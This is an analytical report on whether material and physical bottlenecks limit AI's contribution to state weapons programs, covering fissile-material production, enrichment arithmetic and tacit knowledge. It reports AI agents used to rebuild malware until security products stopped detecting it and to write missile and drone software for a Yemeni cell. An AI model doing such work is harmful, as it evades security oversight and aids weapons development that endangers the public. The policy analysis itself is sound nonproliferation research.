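# Material and physical limits on what AI can add to state weapons programs

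## State weapons programs and the help AI might give them

A state weapons program is an organised government effort to acquire, enlarge or improve an arsenal of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Documented biological programs are rare, and governments have almost always kept them secret. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) credit treaties, inspections and intelligence work for that low number. They argue that these measures worked because fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) is hard to make and the plants that make it are hard to hide.

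Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, technology leaders have warned that AI systems might make weapons easier to develop by supplying expertise. Many weapons specialists reply that governments are held back by a lack of production plants, raw materials and workers with hands-on experience, which software cannot provide, rather than by a lack of expertise. How far this is true depends on the part of the program and on what the government could already do without AI.

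### The stages of a program

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divides the path to a weapon into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Adding the political decision at the start and upkeep at the end, and treating testing separately, gives seven stages that cover nuclear, biological and chemical programs. Some stages are mainly cognitive work (thinking, calculating, writing and advising), while others mainly involve making and moving physical things.

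| Stage | The work | Mainly cognitive or physical |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Leaders weigh the weapon against conventional alternatives and commit money and people | Cognitive, and political |
| Material | The program makes or obtains fissile material, pathogens, or precursors (the chemicals from which chemical agents are made) | Physical |
| Design | Scientists calculate, simulate and choose a weapon that should work | Cognitive |
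| Production | Workers make agents or components in quantity and assemble weapons | Physical |
| Testing | The program finds out whether the design works outside the computer | Physical, with cognitive work in reading the results |
| Delivery | Engineers build missiles or other carriers and write the software that steers them | Mixed |
| Upkeep | Staff inspect, repair and replace ageing weapons and keep their own skills alive | Mixed |

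A weapons program can move no faster than its bottleneck, the step or input in shortest supply. In 1945 the American bottleneck was enriched uranium. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that after a year of enriching uranium, the United States had enough for the one bomb it dropped on Hiroshima and could not have had a second uranium bomb before January 1946. Even if its designers had worked twice as fast, the second bomb would not have been ready any sooner.

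The same wartime program also shows that experts can misjudge which stage will be hard. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two scholars of nuclear weapons design, wrote in The Independent that the physicists first expected the material to be the only difficulty. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The "design" stage in the table is cognitive work, but it required far more work than the theory suggested, and much of that work was hands-on.

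A state must first decide to pursue a weapon, and better technical advice has little to do with that decision. Nathan Paxton, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), argues that a state's long-term strategy forms its intent toward biological weapons long before any laboratory work. AI could still affect that intent without advising anyone. Paxton worries that China, locked out of a technology that Americans describe as possibly ruinous, might revise its view of what the United States intends, including with biological weapons. The US atomic bomb program is a loose precedent. Dennis points out that Washington started it believing it was in a race with Germany, which had decided at about the same time not to pursue a bomb.

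Most writing on proliferation stops at the first weapon, so upkeep gets too little attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade to operate, sustain and modernise its nuclear forces. Participants in the roundtable behind the document said that an existing nuclear enterprise could use AI to simulate explosions and the ageing of warheads, and to predict when equipment will need maintenance, among other things. A state with decades of test data can supply such tools with information that a new nuclear state lacks.

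### Tacit knowledge

Skill lies between the cognitive and the physical. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* adopts MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." A bread recipe, for example, can give the weights and the oven temperature but not the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough.

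The best-known case from weapons history is the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second design centre. Its staff were well trained and had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Dennis takes this as evidence that documents alone do not make a weapons designer. It is good evidence, although the Livermore group had also chosen to try new materials and unfamiliar designs, which would have raised the risk of failure whatever their skill. His figures on training support the same conclusion with less ambiguity. The American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

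Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it. He calls it a "show slower" because early attempts fail more often, trial and error costs money, and the weapon arrives later. Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit forever. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and users now need only training on the machine. One of the main disputes is whether AI can do the same for other skills. Bajema and Zarka think that AI can write down some of what experts know and suggest how to fix a failed step, but that it cannot supply dexterity or judgment under uncertain conditions. Allison and Herzog expect language models to lower the barrier by guiding less experienced staff through steps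 that once needed a veteran.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what it could do with the tools and people it would have had anyway, so it depends on that baseline as much as on the AI. The developer Anthropic uses the word in much the same way in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Other definitions are narrower. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), refers to providing "new capabilities" to a malicious actor, which would exclude helping a government do existing work twice as fast. Bajema and Zarka report that specialists in biological weapons tend to reserve "uplift" for novices and to say "raising the ceiling" when AI improves an actor who is already skilled.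 The broader definition is more useful for states, because a state is seldom a novice and may care a good deal about speed.

Without AI, a novice has a search engine and perhaps a garage, while a state may already have much of what Dennis lists as the prerequisites of a bomb: physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. A state also has legal cover. Allison and Herzog describe "hedging", in which a government builds up advanced nuclear skills inside a lawful civilian program and puts off the decision to make a weapon. The cover is stronger in biology because the same instruments serve vaccine research and weapons research. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that a state program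 mostly has to be deterred.

Given this richer baseline, any single answer from an AI system is worth less to a state, which probably already employs somebody who knows it. But a state can act on far more of the answers. Several experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that an actor who needs AI for basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. A government has laboratories to test them in, and can also train its own models on classified data that no public system has used.

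It is unclear which states would gain most from AI. In their main text, Bajema and Zarka give the advantage to states with strong expertise and resources. In their appendix on nuclear weapons, they expect a larger effect on countries newly pursuing the bomb than on established nuclear powers, whose designs leave little to improve. They add that AI would also be of limited use to a state without classified data. Together, these points suggest that a state with a working nuclear industry but no arsenal yet would gain most, though Bajema and Zarka do not put it that way.

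Organisations can also fail to make good use of the resources they have. AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same institute, and Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucratic friction to slow or derail ambitious projects. Allison and Herzog respond to a similar objection by pointing out that general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

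There are almost no public measurements of how much AI helps state weapons programs. Companies have concentrated on novices. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. For nuclear weapons, the obstacle is secrecy. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports experts' view that it is hard to make progress in assessing the risk without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The discussions it describes turned instead to the security of nuclear sites and materials.

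### AI systems in late 2026

The AI systems that matter now are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software tools. They write and execute code, read the result and try again, while people set the goals and check in occasionally. Much of the skeptical literature is instead about chatbots, which answer questions and sometimes invent the answers. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it described. One operator, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. The operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

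AI agents have also been used in weapons work. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, highlighted a case reported by Anthropic, in which a cell in northern Yemen had three rocket and missile projects, one with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres. The cell used Claude, Anthropic's model, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software.

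In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave models a simulated drone and a fixed number of launches. Each model wrote the flight software, flew the drone, studied the logs and camera frames, then revised the code and flew again. The best model, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches. No model consistently succeeded in settings with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. The researchers concluded that models can now do some tasks that once required scarce, highly trained experts, and they do not expect progress to level off soon. They also stated that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware.

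Two details make these findings more relevant to states. First, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, the misuse Anthropic reported did not involve its most capable class of models, so it shows what actors did with weaker ones. Second, a government does not need an American company's permission, because anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 came close to the leading models at linking a person's accounts across social networks when the evidence was fairly clear, but on the drone tasks its hit rate was 1.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Opus 5.

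### The skeptical claim, strong and weak

Bajema and Zarka's respondents were skeptical, describing AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser." They said it cannot produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, keep a living agent alive until dispersal, or replace experience in assembling and maintaining complex systems. The respondents know the field, and many advise governments, but these are still opinions. Most core questions drew between 17 and 53 respondents, the majority of them in the United States and allied countries. The study also appeared in September 2025, before the agents described above. New models might make its points about invented answers and missing skill out of date, but not its points about uranium.

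The strong form of the claim that physical and material limits constrain AI's contribution holds that AI adds nothing that matters to a state weapons program. Briefly's excerpt of the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* comes close to this view, calling the manufacture of nuclear weapons "a solved problem" and observing that North Korea "didn't need a chatbot's help." That observation is true and proves that AI is unnecessary, but not that it is useless, since North Korea might have built its weapons sooner or more cheaply with better help.

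The weak form is the claim that the physical stages set a ceiling on AI's contribution. Anthropic's weapons researchers accept something like it when they write that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint "for now". Most of Bajema and Zarka's respondents also fit here, because they see AI as an accelerator and so accept that it contributes something. The weak form is much easier to defend, but it is not very informative without an account of how high the ceiling is and what keeps it there. Physical limits are set by nature and stay fixed however much people learn, while engineering limits depend on present equipment, skill and design and can change. Allison and Herzog's case for alarm rests largely on engineering limits. In their worst case, AI systems rival entire weapon design teams within a few years and, combined with 3D printing, help states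 make parts that export controls now keep from them.

AI could help a state weapons program in four ways, and a tight limit on one does not imply a tight limit on the others. It could save time, bringing forward the first weapon or the next improvement. It could reduce the program's need for money and for scarce specialists, who are harder to replace than money. It could let the state build more weapons or pursue several designs at once. It could also aid concealment by reducing the program's signatures, which are the heat, emissions, construction and purchases that outsiders can observe. Of the four, concealment varies most between stages of a program. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium and separating plutonium give off detectable traces or need large plants, whereas the final work of turning the material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories. If AI helps mainly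 with that final work, it will help with the stage that inspectors are already least able to observe.

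## Why a scarce material would limit the value of better advice

Simple arithmetic shows what a physical ceiling on AI's contribution would mean in practice. The starting point comes from computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only to the extent that the job spends time on that part. If AI does a share p of a project s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

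1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If cognitive work takes up 40 per cent of a ten-year program, using AI to double its speed cuts those four years to two and shortens the program to eight. A tenfold speed-up shortens the program to 6.4 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave six years, because the physical work takes as long as before, so improvements beyond a tenfold speed-up can save only about five more months.

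The 40 per cent is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. If cognitive work filled 80 per cent of the time, infinitely fast thinking would cut the same program to two years. The percentage should refer to calendar time on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible duration of a project, because staff hours would be misleading. Suppose four years of design run alongside six years of making material. The program takes six years however fast the designers work, so AI saves no time. The American uranium bomb program was in roughly this position in 1945.

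Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected that people with faster computers tend to take on larger problems. A weapons program could likewise use the extra capacity to compare many more designs, which might improve its first weapon without producing it any sooner.

### Material and cognitive work as complements

Amdahl's law deals with time. To deal with quantity, economists use a formula that combines two inputs into one output. Let M be the supply of a scarce material, C the amount of cognitive work and Y the output, for instance weapons of a given quality per year. Then

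Y = (aM^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on material, and r describes how easily one input can replace the other. When r is below zero, the inputs are complements, so the program needs both, and a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. The further r falls, the closer the formula comes to a fixed recipe, like one engine per car, where spare engines are useless without more car bodies. When r is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking could replace the material entirely. That cannot be right for fissile material, because a nuclear explosion requires it.

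If a is 0.5 and M and C both start at 1, Y is also 1. As C grows without limit while M stays at 1, C^r shrinks to zero because r is negative, and output levels off at 0.5^(1/r). Unlimited cognitive work therefore at most doubles output if r is −1, and raises it by at most about 26 per cent if r is −3.

Nobody has measured r for weapons programs. That would require output figures from many secret programs with different mixes of scientists and material. Economists struggle to measure r even for ordinary production. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply the same formula to the whole economy, with physical production and intelligence as the two inputs. They acknowledge that there is "no direct measurement" of r and borrow a value from research on how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. In *Past Automation and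 Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a large number of tasks instead of two inputs, and assume that the tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Kording and Marinescu's inputs are. Both papers state their assumption as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) and is lower when substitution is harder. The table puts their values into the example above, with a at 0.5 and M fixed at 1.

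| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output if C doubles | Output if C is unlimited | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.83 | Kording and Marinescu |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | Illustration |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.35 | Jones and Tonetti |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | Illustration |

Two defensible assumptions about the economy thus give ceilings of 35 per cent and 183 per cent above the starting point. A weapons program probably has a lower r than the economy, because consumers can switch to other products when one becomes scarce, while a program has to deliver one particular thing. But this is a guess, and how much lower r would be is unknown. The weight a is just as uncertain. If cognitive work had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, an unlimited amount of it would add at most 25 per cent when r is −1.

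The example also assumes that the two inputs start out balanced, which is not true of many programs. If a state has plenty of material but few capable scientists, so that M is 1 and C is 0.25, its output with r at −3 is about 0.31. Unlimited cognitive work would raise that to 1.26, a fourfold increase. The ceiling is the same as before, but this state starts much further below it. This fits the suggestion that a country with a working nuclear industry and no arsenal has the most to gain from AI. A state with many good scientists and very little material would gain almost nothing.

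### What economists have found about bottlenecks and AI

Economists studied this problem long before they applied it to AI. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits the formal version to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, later expanded it. He and his colleague Christopher Tonetti call the scarce inputs "weak links." In a simple version of their model, if an economy had infinite output of every task except one, its total output would equal the output of that task.

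Their most striking evidence is that the share of American private business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than a chip of the 1970s. Computing power became so abundant that its price fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if its value depends on scarcer things used alongside it.

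Jones and Tonetti also estimate that the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from using machines for more tasks. If the same holds for weapons programs, a model that is fairly useful in many stages would be worth more than an excellent one that only helps with design. The 87 per cent figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic."

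The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a similar view of scientific research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Public evidence about AI and weapons is mostly about the second factor, how well a model does a given task.

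Kording and Marinescu explain this limit in terms of effectors, the roboticists' word for anything that acts physically on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence helps people use effectors with less waste. Once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing, which they call "intelligence saturation." In a car factory, smarter controllers can raise throughput and reduce scrap, but the machines still have mechanical limits. A badly run plant therefore has more to gain from good advice than a well-run one, which matters for new weapons programs because they tend to be badly run at first.

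Their evidence that saturation is already happening is uneven. They cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and a 2024 American survey in which users reported saving 5.4 per cent. Those figures describe chatbots, not the agents of late 2026, and a small early effect may only mean that people had not yet learned to use the technology. The evidence from science is stronger. They report, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year across fields, despite growing numbers of researchers and better computers. That shows diminishing returns to intelligence, but the same pattern would appear without any physical bottleneck if good ideas were getting harder to find.

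The main disagreement is over how long bottlenecks will last. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation with AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

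Other modellers have built the critics' point into their equations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The research group Epoch AI uses a single, constant r in its own model, but its paper, *GATE* (2025), calls this treatment of human and AI labour "quite simplified" because the real relationship probably changes over time. Kording and Marinescu likewise allow that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into intelligence tasks. In a weapons program, for example, a good enough simulation could replace some physical tests. Both camps could therefore accept the formula and still disagree about weapons programs in 2040, because only one expects r and the list of physical tasks to stay roughly the same.

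### Amodei on the limits to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots does little good when it has run out of planes. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence," meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and physical laws. He thinks it equally implausible that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

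His main subject is medicine, so the list needs some adjustment for weapons. Production plants run at the same speed whoever advises them, and a new nuclear state lacks test data, so those entries still apply. The constraints that people impose are quite different. A government making weapons in secret can ignore many of the rules that slow down a drug company, but it faces export controls, inspections and the risk of military attack.

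Amodei expects most of these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, then to loosen as it increasingly "routes around" them. Scientists might use it to invent a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or to build an instrument that supplies missing data. He treats only physical laws as absolute. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR to support his view. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that they lacked insight, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

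CRISPR is a good example of a delay that better thinking could have shortened. It is less clear how many such delays remain in weapons production. Governments have known for decades the main ways to make fissile material, but a new program usually lacks a working plant. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and both his commercial interest and his concern about safety lead him to expect large effects.

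Amodei expects the bottleneck to differ between weapons. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that nuclear weapons had required raw materials that were "effectively unavailable." Amodei argues that advances in biology have made materials much easier to obtain, but that the work still takes an enormous amount of expertise. If he is right, the scarce inputs in biology are cognitive work and skill, so material limits on the value of AI advice are much less reassuring for pathogens than for uranium.

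### Four premises and how they can fail

These formulas set a firm limit on AI's help only if four premises hold. The supply of the scarce input must not depend on knowledge. There must be no route to a weapon that avoids that input. Design errors must not force the program to repeat physical steps. Possessing a weapon must be the outcome that matters.

The formula treats the supply of material, M, as fixed. But fissile material comes from plants that people design, run and repair, so advice that improves a plant raises M as well as C. If the plant produces 20 per cent more material, the ceiling rises by 20 per cent. Over longer periods, new knowledge can replace the whole process, as when gas centrifuges displaced less efficient ways of enriching uranium. Robots or automated laboratories may do the same for other physical work. However, a new plant takes years to build, and some limits are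 natural. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and advice cannot change that. The premise is therefore most secure for physical limits and for engineering limits over a few years, and much less secure for engineering limits over a decade or two.

The American wartime program shows how a second route can matter. The United States had no second uranium bomb ready after Hiroshima, but three days later it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Plutonium would not work in the simpler type of bomb that Los Alamos had planned, so the laboratory had to develop a more difficult design. A great deal of extra cognitive work made a different scarce material usable, but the program still needed reactors to produce the plutonium, and it had started building them years earlier. A state that discovers too late that it needs a second route may find that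 it takes just as long as the first.

A government might also settle for another way to threaten its rivals. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A state needs every link to hold to build a weapon, but it can sabotage an opponent by breaking just one. A shortage of uranium is therefore a weak safeguard against a state that mainly wants to hurt an opponent. It still constrains a state that wants a nuclear deterrent against invasion, because hacking is a poor substitute for one.

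Amdahl's law treats the physical work as a fixed block of time, but part of that block may consist of repeated attempts. Suppose the six years of physical work in the ten-year program are three two-year rounds of building and testing, because the first two designs fail. If better analysis catches one of the errors in advance, only two rounds remain and the physical work takes four years. If thinking took no time, the program would then last four years instead of six, even though no machine runs any faster. Amodei makes the related point that AI could help scientists learn more from a first round of experiments so that the second can focus on the key questions.

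If every attempt has the same independent chance q of succeeding, a program needs 1/q attempts on average. Raising q from one in three to one in two reduces the average from three attempts to two. Failed attempts also use up material, so avoiding them leaves more for weapons. Some evidence suggests that AI can raise q, at least for people who start with little skill. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

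Established programs have less room for this kind of gain. If four attempts in five already succeed, even perfect advice reduces the average number of attempts per success only from 1.25 to one. Every program also needs at least one complete physical pass, and the knowledge that would prevent an error sometimes comes only from a failed test. Still, skilled people do fail, as the Livermore laboratory's first two tests showed. Of the four premises, the one about repeated steps looks the weakest for a state attempting something new, because early failures are normal and each one takes time.

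Possession is a reasonable measure for a state that only wants its first bomb, but many governments have other aims. A country that is hedging can shorten the final steps to a bomb by doing cognitive work in advance. A country that already has an arsenal may want more accurate missiles or longer-lasting warheads, neither of which requires more fissile material. Secrecy can also matter as much as speed. Allison and Herzog assume a ceiling as a "stylized proxy" for material limits and still find that faster technical progress raises the risk of an undetected program.

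Even for a first bomb, a limited time saving can have a large effect. In the ten-year example, faster thinking can save at most four years. A neighbouring government that had planned on ten years to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare its defences could then have only six.

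## Producing enriched uranium and plutonium

Fissile material is the standard example of a scarce input that advice cannot replace. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call its production the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Advice from AI could help a great deal if governments have mainly lacked knowledge, but it will change little if physical processes limit how fast the material can be produced. Some governments had access to equipment and plans and still failed, apparently because they managed the work badly.

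### The two routes and what they cost

On the uranium route, a program enriches natural uranium, which is almost all uranium-238, by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants have to exploit a difference in mass of about 1 per cent. On the plutonium route, a reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and a second plant separates the plutonium chemically. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the separation requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

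The United States produced both enriched uranium and plutonium during the Second World War. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., Brookings Institution, 1998) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project through 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63 per cent of that, and Hanford, which made plutonium, for 21 per cent. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed and assembled the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent. Most of the rest went on raw materials, other research and overheads.

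These shares show where the money went, but they don't prove that the bomb was a manufacturing problem, as is often claimed. The money spent on material also paid for a great deal of research, because nobody had built such plants before. The project ran several enrichment methods in parallel because no one knew which would work, and better knowledge in 1942 would have saved a large part of the cost. Cost shares also don't measure time on the critical path, so Los Alamos could have cost little and still delayed the bomb.

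Later technology made uranium enrichment much cheaper. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser to the US State Department. Oak Ridge's largest enrichment plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, engineers had the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could then build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

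Oak Ridge was large and expensive because of an engineering limit that new knowledge later removed. But the savings came from a different machine, which was not available for about two decades. Advice on how to run the wartime plant better could not have produced similar savings.

### Significant quantities and separative work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, counts fissile material in "significant quantities." A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they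 differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

A significant quantity is therefore an accounting threshold for inspectors. The NRDC considers the thresholds far too high and has proposed cutting them to about an eighth of their current values. If it is right, every estimate of how long a state needs for its first bomb is too long, including the ones below. A plant of a given size would still produce the same amount of material.

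Engineers express that relation in separative work units, which measure the effort of dividing a quantity of uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. The commonly published figure is that one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, starting from natural uranium. It is approximate because it depends partly on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves behind in its waste. The time a plant needs is then

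time = 5,000 / (separative work units the plant performs per year)

The table applies this to three imaginary plants. The last column is for the case where better operation, with or without AI, raises a plant's output by a fifth.

| Capacity (units per year) | Time for one significant quantity | Time with 20 per cent more output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 years | 4 years 2 months |
| 5,000 | 1 year | 10 months |
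| 20,000 | 3 months | 2.5 months |

In the formula, staff knowledge matters only through its effect on capacity. Exceptional scientists with the smallest plant would need years to produce what mediocre operators of the largest could produce in three months. The 5,000 units are close to a strict physical limit, since they follow from the composition of natural uranium and of the product. Capacity is an engineering matter that depends on how many machines a state has, how much each one does and how much of the time they run. Knowledge can improve all three.

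Here too, a badly run plant has the most to gain from good advice. Advice could double production at a plant that gets half the output its machines could deliver, but could add only about 5 per cent at one that already gets 95 per cent. To produce more than its existing machines can deliver, the state has to make more machines or better ones, which requires manufacturing and construction.

The formula also assumes that the state starts from natural uranium. Most of the separative work is done by the time uranium reaches the low enrichment that power stations use, so a state that already has a stock of enriched uranium needs much less additional plant time.

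Plutonium production faces similar physical limits. Operators can only modestly raise the rate at which a reactor of a given power makes plutonium. They also normally let spent fuel cool before processing it, and expertise cannot speed up radioactive decay.

### Kemp's argument that most states could enrich uranium

A plant's size determines how fast it can produce material, but how hard it is for a state to get the plant is a separate question. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that it has become fairly easy. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments, and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials.

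MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, adds that his team spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT that technology had once been a barrier but that the barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s." In Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he explains that the technologies needed for a bomb have not advanced while the abilities of states have grown. A machine that required the best workshops in 1960 no longer does.

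Summaries of the article differ slightly on how many countries developed enrichment on their own. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen of the twenty that built enrichment facilities, while Nextgov refers to fourteen that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Either number is strong evidence against the view that enrichment is beyond most governments.

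Kemp's estimate of design time is the most useful figure for judging what AI could add. Countries that ran their own simple centrifuge programs took about two years on average to arrive at a design, while Pakistan, which worked from imported plans, took about six. Most of the engineers worked decades ago, without modern simulation software or AI agents. AI could therefore have shortened the design step of the independent programs by at most about two years on average.

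Kemp's findings weaken arguments on both sides of the debate about AI. Most states could apparently make the material for a bomb if they tried, which undercuts the belief that scarce material keeps the bomb out of reach. There is also less reason to fear that AI will reveal a missing secret, because on his account the secret stopped mattering around forty years ago. AI's remaining contribution would be to shorten the time between a decision and a working plant.

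A state with a design still has much to do before it has a working plant, and more before it has a bomb. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never went on to build weapons, so their experience is little guide to the later stages or to poorer states. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, stresses that Kemp does not think export controls are useless. They force a state to develop the technology itself and to spend time on troubleshooting, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines. AI agents are now good at troubleshooting, at least in software, so AI seems more likely to shorten this delay than the others.

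The formula also applies to Kemp's small plant, so his argument makes a first bomb look easier than an arsenal. The plant makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, so a state that wants ten bombs has to wait ten years, build ten such plants or build a larger one.

If so many states could make fissile material, the low number of nuclear powers needs another explanation. Allison and Herzog credit treaties and monitoring, while Kemp gives more weight to motive. He told MIT News that most countries seem satisfied with the capability alone, and that many value their ties with the United States more than a weapon. Jenkins supports him, counting only nine states known or suspected of secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two explanations overlap, because the chance of being caught affects whether a government wants to try. But if Kemp is right about motive, a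 modest technical improvement from AI would matter mainly for the few countries that have already decided to build a weapon.

### The Khan network and the trouble with imported plans

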